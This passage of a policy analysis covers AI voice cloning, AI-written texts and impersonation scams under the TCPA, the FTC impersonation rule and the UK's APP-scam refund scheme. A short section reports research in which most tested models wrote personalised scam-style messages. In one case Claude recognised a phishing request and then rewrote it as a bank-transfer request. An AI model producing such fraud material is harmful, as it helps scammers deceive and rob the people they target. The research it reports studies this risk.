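For years many federal courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. That ended on 20 June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three for a chiropractic practice that had sued over unsolicited fax advertisements, which the TCPA also regulates. An FCC interpretation had counted against the practice's claim. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Court held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must interpret statutes for themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

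The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which argues for business interests, described the decision as a fundamental reorientation of TCPA lawsuits. The decision can help either side. The plaintiff benefited in *McLaughlin*, but a company that uses AI callers can now ask a judge to disregard the 2024 ruling. That ruling's basic conclusion would probably survive, because it's hard to read "artificial voice" as excluding a synthetic one. The part about conversation is more open to challenge, because it relies on the FCC's own soundboard decision.

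Callers can already show consent more easily in three states. FCC rules require written consent for automated sales calls, but on 25 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of Texas* that the Act requires only "prior express consent", which a person can give aloud. The decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026) explains. The plaintiff, a customer, had received recorded messages about renewing a pest-control inspection. The law firm Olshan, in *In the Fifth Circuit, Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as “Express Consent”* (2026), reads the case as holding that he consented by giving the company his mobile number.

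The result is sensible for a customer and a company he had hired. It is more worrying as a general rule, because consent limits the number of calls only while it is hard to get. Shops, clinics and websites routinely collect phone numbers. If giving a number counts as agreeing to automated calls, a company can get permission from a million people just by keeping a customer database. A stranger who bought a list of numbers would still lack consent, so the consent requirement continues to restrict the callers people mind most.

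### AI agents on the line

Published decisions leave open whether judges will agree with the FCC about software that carries on a whole conversation, but several rulings bear on the question. The most helpful to recipients is *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, although the recipient lost that case. In January 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the voice rule applies only when a caller uses the artificial voice to begin the call. The majority was concerned with people who pick up and immediately have to listen to a machine. This happens when an AI agent speaks first, however well it converses afterwards.

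The same reasoning leaves a gap in the law for calls that a person begins. The majority in *Howard* thought a live caller could lawfully ask whether the recipient would like to hear a recording. According to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not Violate the TCPA*, an Illinois trial judge had gone further. The judge reasoned that to "make" a call means to dial, place or initiate it, so the law does not cover a recording played later in a live call.

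If a company pays someone $18 an hour to say hello and then pass each call to an AI agent, a ten-second greeting costs 5 cents, and one greeter can open 360 conversations an hour. In the earlier example, the gain would fall from 49 cents to 44 cents at worst. At that price, the human opening would do little to serve its purpose of separating personal calls from mass ones.

Recipients also have to know that they were talking to a machine. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* reports that a judge let a claim against the insurance marketer Assurance IQ go ahead partly because the plaintiff had described a voice with an "unnaturally perfect" sound. The plaintiff could describe it that way because the voice was slightly wrong. As synthetic voices improve, only the caller will know that a call used one, and recipients who suspect nothing will have no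 reason to sue. The FCC's rules require automated callers to identify the business responsible, but a caller willing to ignore the consent rule will probably ignore that one too.

### Text messages

AI can write a different text for every recipient and answer the replies, so the falling cost of conversation may matter most in texting. The wording of the 1991 law also fits texting worst, because nobody sent a text message until 1992.

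The text in *Howard* came with a video of Ivanka Trump that played only if the recipient pressed a button. The majority followed a 2009 Ninth Circuit precedent in accepting that a text is a "call", but dismissed the claim because the text arrived silently and Howard would have had to choose to play the voice. The dissent accused the majority of changing "make" a call into "begin" a call. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result an invented exemption in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

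In a 2026 blog post about the case, *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that statutes written for one medium eventually collapse as media converge, and that it makes no sense to apply a telephone law to the delivery of video files. His argument goes too far for the voice rule, which still works on ordinary phone calls, but it describes the law on texting well.

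On 14 July 2026 the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, who said that Blackstone kept sending them marketing texts after they had asked it to stop. They had sued under the Do Not Call provisions, in which section 227(c)(5) lets a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" in 12 months. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026), the judges looked up the phrase in dictionaries and concluded that in 1991 it meant communication by sound. They also noticed that nearby provisions use the phrase "telephone call or message", which suggested that Congress had meant something narrower by "call" alone.

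The decision covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) stress that companies' duties under Section 227(b) and state texting laws remain in force. In April 2026 an Arizona judge had ruled the opposite way, citing binding Ninth Circuit precedent. The plaintiff, whose number had been on the Do Not Call Registry since 2004, said that a convenience store chain and its marketing company had sent him 350 texts, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text messages* (2026). At up to $500 each, those texts could bring him as much as $175,000 in Arizona, while a plaintiff in Illinois could recover nothing for them under the same provision.

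The table sets out where this leaves texts written by AI.

| Message | Position under the federal Act |
|---|---|
| Any text to numbers from a random or sequential generator | Needs consent where courts treat a text as a "call", as the Ninth Circuit does |
| Sales text to a number on the Do Not Call Registry, or to someone who told the company to stop | FCC rules prohibit it, but recipients cannot sue under 227(c)(5) in the Seventh Circuit; trial judges elsewhere disagree with one another |
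| Text with a voice clip or video that the recipient must choose to play | Outside the voice rule in the Ninth Circuit |
| Chatbot conversation by text, sent to a stored list | Outside the voice rule; the Do Not Call rules apply only if it is selling something |
| Political text sent to a stored list | No consent needed |

A California trial judge held in 2022 that chatbots' texts are not an artificial or prerecorded voice, JD Supra reported. Every row of the table is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If a swindler texts a million people from a stolen list, with a different AI-written story for each, he commits fraud against those who pay, but the TCPA gives the rest no claim unless the texts offer something for sale. State laws may fill part of the gap. American Legal Blogger (2026) notes that many states have their own versions of the Act, sometimes called mini-TCPAs,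 which may cover texts.

### The petition to exempt political calls

Because campaigns fall outside the Do Not Call rules and can easily avoid using an autodialer, the voice rule is the main federal limit on how many people they can call by machine. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a right-leaning group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to lift that limit for mobile phones. Under its proposal, political callers could use recorded or AI voices without consent, as long as they let people opt out and called each person no more than three times in 30 days.

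The Club for Growth argues that the current rules are outdated and dampen free speech. It says the waiver would let political groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also points out that political groups may already make automated calls to landlines without consent. Swenson reports that the waiver would cover both recordings and live conversations run by language models.

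In 2020, political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the entire mobile-phone ban on free-speech grounds. The Court kept the ban but struck out an exception for collectors of government debt, because it favoured one kind of speech. A waiver for political calls alone might draw the same objection.

Opponents of the petition include Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three FCC commissioners, who predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The National Consumer Law Center made a similar case in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), warning of deepfakes that mimic familiar voices. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Swenson that laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but that the change would weaken a major deterrent. He also worried about what an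 AI agent might record. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said such an agent could make false promises on a candidate's behalf.

Harper's point about deterrence is the strongest of these. Kramer's acquittal shows how a case can fail when it depends on proving what a caller intended and whether an election law applies. The consent rule avoids both questions, but the waiver would remove that rule for political calls to mobiles.

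The three-call limit restricts how often one group may call one person, but not how many calls the group may make in total. A group with 100 million mobile numbers could place 300 million calls in 30 days without exceeding the limit. At a cent per call that would cost $3 million, where at a dollar per call it would have cost $300 million. The limit also applies to each caller separately. If 40 groups each made all their allowed calls to the same voter in the month before an election, the voter would get 120 calls, or four a day, and would have to opt out 40 times to stop them.

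A supporter could fairly reply that three calls from one campaign are not a great burden, and that the burden on any one phone depends on how many groups call. Few groups called when calling was expensive. Cheap AI agents would let a school board candidate call every voter in the district, which might be good for local democracy but would also add another caller. Landlines are a discouraging precedent. Goldman gave one up in 2025, describing it as a magnet for telemarketers, although the complaint was about illegal sales calls, not campaign calls.

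The FCC invited comments on the petition and set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for replies. On 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the petition as pending.

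## Cloned voices and the US impersonation rule

Telephone consent rules apply whether or not a caller lies. When someone lies about who is calling and takes the victim's money, the case can go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under its general ban on deceptive practices. In 2024 the FTC added a rule specifically against posing as a government body or a business. The rule made almost nothing newly illegal, and the FTC wanted it mainly to get victims' money back faster.

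### What the rule covers

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or one of their officers, or to falsely claim a connection with one. "Materially" means in a way likely to affect someone's choices about goods or services. Businesses include charities, and officers include ordinary employees, so the rule covers a caller who falsely claims to work in a bank's fraud department. As with the general ban, the FTC doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive. To get civil penalties as well as refunds, it has to show that the impersonator knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that the conduct was deceptive and broke the rule.

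The rule doesn't name any technique. Commenters wanted the FTC to mention spoofed phone numbers and lookalike web addresses, but it declined, reasoning that no list could be complete or keep up with scammers. The rule therefore needs no special clause to cover cloned voices. Dickinson recommends this kind of drafting, and it works here because the rule treats an actor, a recording and software alike.

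Political speech is outside the rule, so it would not have helped against the fake Biden calls.

### Why the FTC needed a rule to recover money

For about 40 years, the FTC asked federal courts to make deceptive companies repay their customers under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds for deception in general under section 19, but it must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

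When a defendant has broken a specific rule, the FTC can ask a court for refunds without first going through the administrative stage, and it can also ask for penalties. In the formula for a scammer's gain, this raises F, the cost of getting caught, and slightly raises q, because each case takes less staff time. The gain does not change for a scammer abroad whom the FTC cannot sue.

### The grandson's voice

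On the day it finalized the rule, in February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. Lina Khan, then its chair, said fraudsters were using AI to impersonate people "with eerie precision and at a much wider scale".

The existing rule covers a caller who clones a bank manager's voice, but not one who clones a grandson's voice and begs for bail money, unless the scam also includes a pretend lawyer or court official. Both callers commit fraud and violate the general ban on deception, but the FTC can quickly seek refunds only from the fake bank manager. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, the proposal would also cover the fake profiles that romance scammers use. Several commenters told the FTC that romance and grandparent scams produce fewer reports than government and business impersonation,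 but that their median victim often loses more.

The FTC held a hearing on the proposal on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. Crowell & Moring's *How FTC Consumer Protection May Fare Under Reg Freeze* explains that this left the new leadership to decide what to do with the proposal. The hearing is the last event in the timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, kept by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that spoke there. In September 2026 the FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* still covered only those two groups. The FTC now describes the Biden years as "a period of overactive rulemaking" and prefers to enforce existing law. The rule therefore still does not cover the scam for which voice cloning seems best suited.

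### What enforcement has recovered

*FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the FTC had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect. *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the agency had brought 14 enforcement actions. Neither mentions a case involving AI. When the FTC issued the rule, its examples of scams it could now pursue included government seals on letters, misspelled web addresses and callers who claim to be from "the Clerk's Office", none of which requires a cloned voice.

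The 14 actions brought in a little under $6 million each on average. Their total over two and a half years is about 2% of the $3.5 billion in imposter scam losses reported for 2025 alone (FTC, 2026). At the same average, refunding one year's reported losses would take about 600 cases. The rule has made each case easier to win, but the number of cases the FTC can bring still limits what victims get back.

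The FTC also got 19 websites impersonating the agency taken offline by notifying the companies that register web addresses. This is much faster than a lawsuit, but it returns no money, and a scammer can register another lookalike address for a few dollars. During the rulemaking, commenters urged the FTC to make these companies verify their customers' identities. The FTC refused, saying this was beyond the rule's scope.

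### How much of the loss involves AI

According to Newsroom America, imposter scams were the most reported fraud in the FTC's 2025 data, and reported losses had nearly tripled since 2020. AI does not explain all of the increase. Reported losses to business impersonators had already risen from $453 million in 2021 to $670 million in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of impersonation scams that use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. Complaint statistics are poorly suited to filling the gap, because they record what victims noticed. A woman who has paid a caller posing as her grandson knows afterwards that it wasn't him, but she can't tell whether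 she heard software, a good mimic or a stranger on a bad line. A complaint form can ask about AI, but many victims would have to answer that they don't know.

Trends in AI-labelled complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason. As cloning improves, fewer victims will notice anything odd, so complaints that mention AI could fall even as scammers use it more. Publicity about deepfakes could raise the count by leading people to blame AI for an ordinary impostor. Equipment seized from scammers would be better evidence of AI use than complaint counts.

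The FBI runs its own complaint centre, and some victims report to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. Many victims never report.

Loss figures also leave out every failed attempt. The FTC (2026) received nearly 1.1 million reports about robocalls in the 2025 fiscal year. YouMail estimates that there are about 50 billion robocalls a year, which works out to one report for roughly every 45,000 calls. Many of those calls were wanted, but the ratio still shows how rarely people report unwanted calls to an agency.

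### Imitating how someone writes

Experiments can measure some of what complaints miss. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue that researchers and policymakers have focused on fake voices, images and video and overlooked text that imitates how a particular person writes.

The main evidence Iofinova and colleagues give is an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who adapted a small, freely available language model to individual people's emails. When the model was adapted to about 75 emails from one person, human judges rated more than half of its messages genuine, even after being warned to be suspicious. The adaptation took a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200. Iofinova and colleagues also tested a $2,500 laptop and found that it could write a 200-word email in about 20 seconds, or 4,320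 emails a day if it ran continuously. If the laptop lasted only a year, each email would cost about a sixth of a cent, not counting electricity.

Someone who rates an email genuine might still not send money in response, and a friend knows things that a judge doesn't. One sample message imitates an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose emails later became public. The fake employee asks a friend for a loan to replace a broken phone and explains that she can only afford a beeper, which the friend might well doubt.

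Email scams this cheap can be profitable even if almost all of the messages fail. If a victim loses $500, a scam at a sixth of a cent per email breaks even with one success in about 300,000. The supply of writing samples is a tighter limit, because the scammer needs a few dozen messages from each person to imitate. Iofinova and colleagues point out that criminals can use stolen correspondence, which researchers cannot.

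They give several reasons why text is harder to police than other deepfakes. Anyone can run these models on their own computer, where no company sees the output. A short email also contains too little text for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. And the requests look ordinary. In their tests of several commercial and open models, most complied with requests for messages such as a confession to a friend about stealing cash from her wallet. In one test, Anthropic's Claude recognised a phishing request but then wrote a version that replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer. Newer models may handle such requests better, but it will still be hard to tell a scammer from a user who really does need to borrow money for a phone.

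Many deepfake laws cover only a person's image or voice, so the charge that they neglect text is fair. It is much weaker against fraud law, which has always covered forged letters. The FTC's rule already applies to an email in the style of a company's finance director. It doesn't cover an email in the style of a friend or the grandson's cloned voice, because neither impersonates a business or government agency. Extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals would cover both without mentioning text or audio, which is a good reason to fix the old category before writing a new one.

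### When the maker of a tool has to act

The FTC's first draft of the rule, in 2022, would also have banned supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking* quotes the FTC's example of a violator, a person who makes and sells fake badges of the IRS, the US tax agency. Supporters said the ban would help against scammers abroad, because many depend on American payment processors and internet companies that US courts can reach.

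Most commenters on the clause liked the idea but worried that the wording did not require the supplier to know anything about the fraud. The cable industry's trade association wanted the clause to apply only if the thing supplied was deceptive in itself and the supplier knew that someone would use it for impersonation. The FTC dropped the clause from the final rule, noting that it knew of no other FTC rule with one like it. It then proposed a new version that would apply to firms, including AI platforms, that "know or have reason to know" of the harmful use.

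The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies backed the new version because suppliers often act as gatekeepers. Romance scams, for example, depend on dating sites. The groups that asked the FTC for a hearing included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in generative AI, and several technology trade associations. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier clause "at this time", and it has not revived it.

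By then the FTC had already pursued a toolmaker without any such rule. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate testimonials and reviews. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC accused it in September 2024 of violating the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, in one of five cases in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged that users could get genuine-sounding reviews with very little input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order*. The FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

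JD Supra notes that Rytr had posted no reviews itself, so the FTC argued in part that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. Rytr settled without admitting liability. The order, which became final in December 2024, banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

The FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented from the consent order against the AI company Rytr. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. A year later Ferguson was chair, and on 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador, by then the only members of the five-seat commission, set the order aside, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

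Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC found the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation. The FTC also found that the order did nothing for consumers and burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for the FTC to review its past orders. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau criticised condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025). The FTC said it would still pursue people who use AI to break the law, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

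A later administration could drop the argument about innovation as easily as this one adopted it. The legal argument is more durable and has some merit. Plenty of people might want help wording an honest review of a hotel, so "likely only use" is a strong claim about the whole feature. But it is quite plausible for the heaviest users. Someone who generates 10,000 reviews in a month produces more than 300 a day, too many for one customer to base on real experience.

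The number of reviews was the best evidence in the case, but the order banned the feature for all users and the reversal lifted the ban entirely. A limit of, say, 50 reviews a month per account would not have affected honest users. Heavy users could have opened more accounts, but each one would have added to their costs.

Treating a supplier's conduct as fraud usually requires showing that the supplier knew about the misuse, and the volume of use can also help show this. A company with a million customers can't know what each one intends, but it can see which accounts produce quantities that make no sense for an honest user. This would give regulators a workable basis for holding toolmakers responsible without condemning the tool.

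Cloned voices need a different test, because a single recording can do a lot of harm. A fake tax badge is deceptive as soon as someone makes it, but a cloned voice isn't necessarily, since people clone their own voices for narration or after an illness. The maker would have to find out whose voice it is and whether that person agreed. One check per voice is a small burden when a scammer can use the voice for many calls.

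Both tests work only for companies that run the software themselves, because the developer of a downloadable model doesn't see the accounts or the voices. A duty on hosted services would push some abusers towards downloadable models, although amateurs like the magician who made the Biden recording would probably find those harder to use.

### Advertising platforms

The FTC has since turned to platforms, a different kind of intermediary. On 24 September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the impersonation rule to address their role in promoting scams (FTC, 2026). It is interested in how platforms optimise advertising, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). Optimisation software learns which users respond to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them. If the advertisement impersonates a bank, the software directs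 it towards the people most likely to believe it, which raises p.

The notice criticises platforms for profiting from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). It also says that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

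The commissioners who cleared Rytr can pursue platforms without contradicting themselves. A platform receives each advertisement, takes money for showing it and chooses the audience, whereas Rytr only produced drafts that someone else might post. A platform can also check an advertiser once, however many people see the advertisement. The case for placing a duty on platforms is therefore stronger than it was for Rytr, and it doesn't depend on whether the advertiser used AI.

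The public had until 30 November 2026 to respond, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks federal notices. The existing rule took 27 months to get from its first notice to its effective date, with hardly any opposition. At that pace, a rule for platforms would take effect around the end of 2028, and platforms are likely to oppose it more strongly.

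## Scam payments: authorized or unauthorized

The FTC can win refunds only from impostors it can find and sue, so most victims ask their bank for the money first. In the United States, the bank usually has to refund a transfer that a thief sent, but not one that a scammer talked the customer into sending. The United Kingdom dropped that distinction for most domestic transfers in October 2024, and an evaluation of the first year shows the effects of moving the loss from customers to banks.

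### The American line

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. When a customer reports such a transfer, the bank must investigate promptly, report the result within three business days of finishing, and correct an error within one business day of finding it.

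A bank can't make a customer bear more of the loss for being careless, such as by writing a PIN on a debit card. A transfer is still unauthorized if the customer fell for a trick that only gave the scammer a way into the account. For example, if a caller posing as the bank's security team gets a customer to read out a login code and uses it to empty the account, the transfer is unauthorized because the customer did not start it.

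If the same caller persuades the customer to open the banking app and send the money, the transfer falls outside the definition because the customer started it. It also doesn't fit the regulation's other kinds of error, such as a wrong amount or a bookkeeping mistake.

### One call, two outcomes

Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a call from someone using a clone of her son's voice. The caller says he has crashed a rental car and has to pay $4,000 before the company will let him go.

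In one version of the scam, he offers to make the transfer himself if she reads out her banking password and the code the bank has just texted her. She does, and he sends $4,000 from her account. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out how much of such a loss a customer can owe. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for slower reports, and there is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft. The higher limits apply only to later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. The scammer made one transfer, so the woman owes at most $50 even if she takes three weeks to report it, and the bank loses at least $3,950.

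The bank also logs the dispute, investigates it, reports the result and credits the account. The $3,950 then counts among the bank's own fraud losses, and a manager can compare it with the price of better security.

In the other version, the son gives his mother the details of an account that supposedly belongs to the rental company, and she sends the $4,000 herself. She bears the whole loss. Her bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the scammer has probably moved it by then, and Regulation E does not require a refund. The bank's systems show an ordinary payment made from her usual phone with the right password. If she disputes it, the bank can close the case by noting that she authorized the transfer. The amount is also below the $5,000 threshold at which US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The bank has lost nothing, so a manager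 who wants to spend money on stopping such payments cannot justify it with savings.

The scammer collects $4,000 either way, and however convincing the voice was, it has no bearing on who pays.

### Arguments about moving the line

Banks defend the distinction partly on the principle that they should carry out customers' instructions, as customers normally want them to. A bank that second-guesses payments will delay many honest ones. Banks also point to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will cover the loss. Some customers might even invent a scam to get a refund. And banks can't see the phone calls or social networks where scams happen.

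Consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center, want Regulation E to cover payments that scammers induce. One reply to the argument about care is that the law has for decades protected customers who write their PIN on their card, and this hasn't made people noticeably reckless with their cards. Another is that the banks have more information than the mother. She hears one frightening call, but her bank can see that she has never paid this account before, and the receiving bank may be able to see that the account opened last week and has since taken money from ten strangers. The receiving bank provided the scammer's account, but it owes no refund in the second version of the scam. If interventions should target the party best placed to prevent the harm, as Curl and Rozenshtein argue, the two banks are better targets than the mother.

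The consumer groups have the stronger case on information. The dispute about moral hazard is harder to settle by argument alone, and the United States has no national rule that would test it. The Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, introduced in Congress in August 2024, would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to induced payments and split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions, but it did not pass. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, began requiring refunds for some impostor scams in 2023 but did not publish its full criteria. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the UK was still the only country to mandate refunds for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money personally.

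### What the UK changed

Many large UK banks had already promised refunds under a voluntary code from 2019, which covered about 90% of the relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). How much victims got back therefore depended a good deal on their bank.

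The Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory from 7 October 2024. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday UK bank transfers. The Bank of England set similar requirements for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. The customer's firm must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can recover half from the firm that received the payment. The customer's firm may deduct an excess of up to £100.

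Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who ignored warnings or otherwise fell well short of reasonable care. The threshold is gross negligence, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Firms can't apply this exception or the excess to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

If the mother lived in Leeds and sent about £3,000 (the equivalent of $4,000), she would normally get back at least £2,900, and the two firms would share the cost. Her bank would also have to record the claim, its value and its outcome, and pass the data to the operator of Faster Payments, so a claim that would leave almost no trace in Ohio would be counted in a regulator's statistics.

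The rule depends on whether there was deception, regardless of the technique or who sent the payment. It therefore covers scams that use a cloned voice, a forged invoice or a fake puppy advertisement, without the regulator having to mention AI.

### Measuring the first year

The regulator hired Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the policy. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 payment firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments. It also gathered 15 survey responses and 25 interviews with payment firms, consumer groups and others.

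Frontier compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams from October 2024 to September 2025, and treated the months between as a transition because firms were already preparing for the rule. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, so a payment made before the rule counted as pre-rule even if the victim complained a year later. Recent victims had had less time to notice the scam, so Frontier included only scams reported within six months when measuring value, and only those reported within three months when measuring number. It used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to account for a regular summer peak.

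The value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent. The number of scam payments fell by less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, so the average payment was smaller. Firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. Refunds cost the industry about the same in total as before, because the higher rate applied to a smaller sum.

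The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. On 30 October 2024, a new law also gave firms more time to hold payments they suspected of being fraudulent, and that same month the regulator extended a name-checking service to more firms. Frontier thinks most of the benefit of name checks came earlier, because the largest banks began adopting them in 2020.

Its main evidence that the refund rule mattered is the pattern across firms. Among the five that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it did not fall at all. This is what one would expect if the rule worked, since the firms with the worst records had the most to lose from the new liability. Chance would produce some of the same pattern, because a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would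 probably have improved anyway. But falls of more than half at all five firms are large, and the interviews also suggest that the rule mattered. One firm outside the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review, after which it introduced new machine-learning models and a system for holding risky payments. It called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

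The change was clearest among firms that received the payments, hardly any of which had covered scam losses before. Firms invested in detecting mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move the proceeds. Code members mostly said that the rule had sped up work they were already planning.

A refund rule deters scammers only if firms respond by stopping more payments, and UK firms did. They were much less successful at recovering money already sent, getting back 16% of the value of refundable claims. If controls cut the income of the scammer in the earlier example by a fifth, the gain per attempt would fall from 49 cents to 39 cents, so the scam would still be profitable.

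### What it cost

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting. Frontier subtracted this from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The cost figure is rough because it scales up answers from 17 firms that found it hard to separate the rule's effects from spending they would have done anyway. For most firms, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6%.

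Frontier then adjusted for slow-burning scams that victims had not yet reported, which might add £18 million to the benefit if they had fallen at the same rate as other scams. It also adjusted for scams that used international transfers, which had grown by £39 million a year and are not covered by the rule. If the rule caused all of that growth, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because online payments and AI tools would have increased fraud even without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. On these figures, the policy roughly broke even in its first year and moved a good deal of the loss away from victims.

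### Did customers become careless?

When it announced the findings, the regulator reported no evidence of reckless behaviour by consumers. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% because they concluded that the customer had made the scam up. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* adds that victims who got refunds said in the regulator's survey that they felt more vigilant afterwards.

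The UK's refund rule did not cause widespread carelessness in its first year, but this is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it looks. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, and a refund people haven't heard of can't make them less careful. The first year doesn't show what would happen if most people knew about it. Firms also told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

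### Four refund rates

Published figures for the share of losses that victims get back range from 61% to 97%. They differ mainly in which losses they include.

| Rate | Source | What the refunds are a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | UK Finance, the banks' trade body | All APP losses in claims closed in 2025, including business and international payments |
| 65% | Frontier Economics | Confirmed APP scam losses over Faster Payments, which at most firms include excluded types such as payments to crypto exchanges |
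| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator | Claims that firms accepted as refundable under the rule, October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator | "In-scope" claims, with no published formula |

The 88% comes from a Payment Systems Regulator (2026) dashboard, which reports that victims received £316 million over 18 months. In that time customers made about 438,300 claims, and firms accepted 301,500 as refundable. The calculation excludes the other claims. Some were not scams, such as disputes with a builder over poor work, but others were scams that fell outside the rule.

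The Payment Systems Regulator gave the 97% figure when it announced Frontier's findings, but did not explain how it was calculated. The figure most likely leaves out money the rule does not require firms to refund. In the 88% figure, the excess and everything above £85,000 count as unrefunded losses. If firms kept back a £100 excess on half of the 301,500 accepted claims, that would come to about £15 million, or 4% of the money. Frontier puts the value above the cap at a little under 5%. Together, these two amounts would account for most of the gap between the figures.

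The 88% and 97% figures mostly show how far firms comply with the rule. The 65% and 61% figures are better guides to how much of a typical pound lost to a scammer is returned. The dashboard shows its 88% beside a rate of 61% for 2024, with a note that the comparison is only indicative. The Payment Systems Regulator has said that direct comparisons with earlier data aren't possible, partly because the definition of an APP scam changed.

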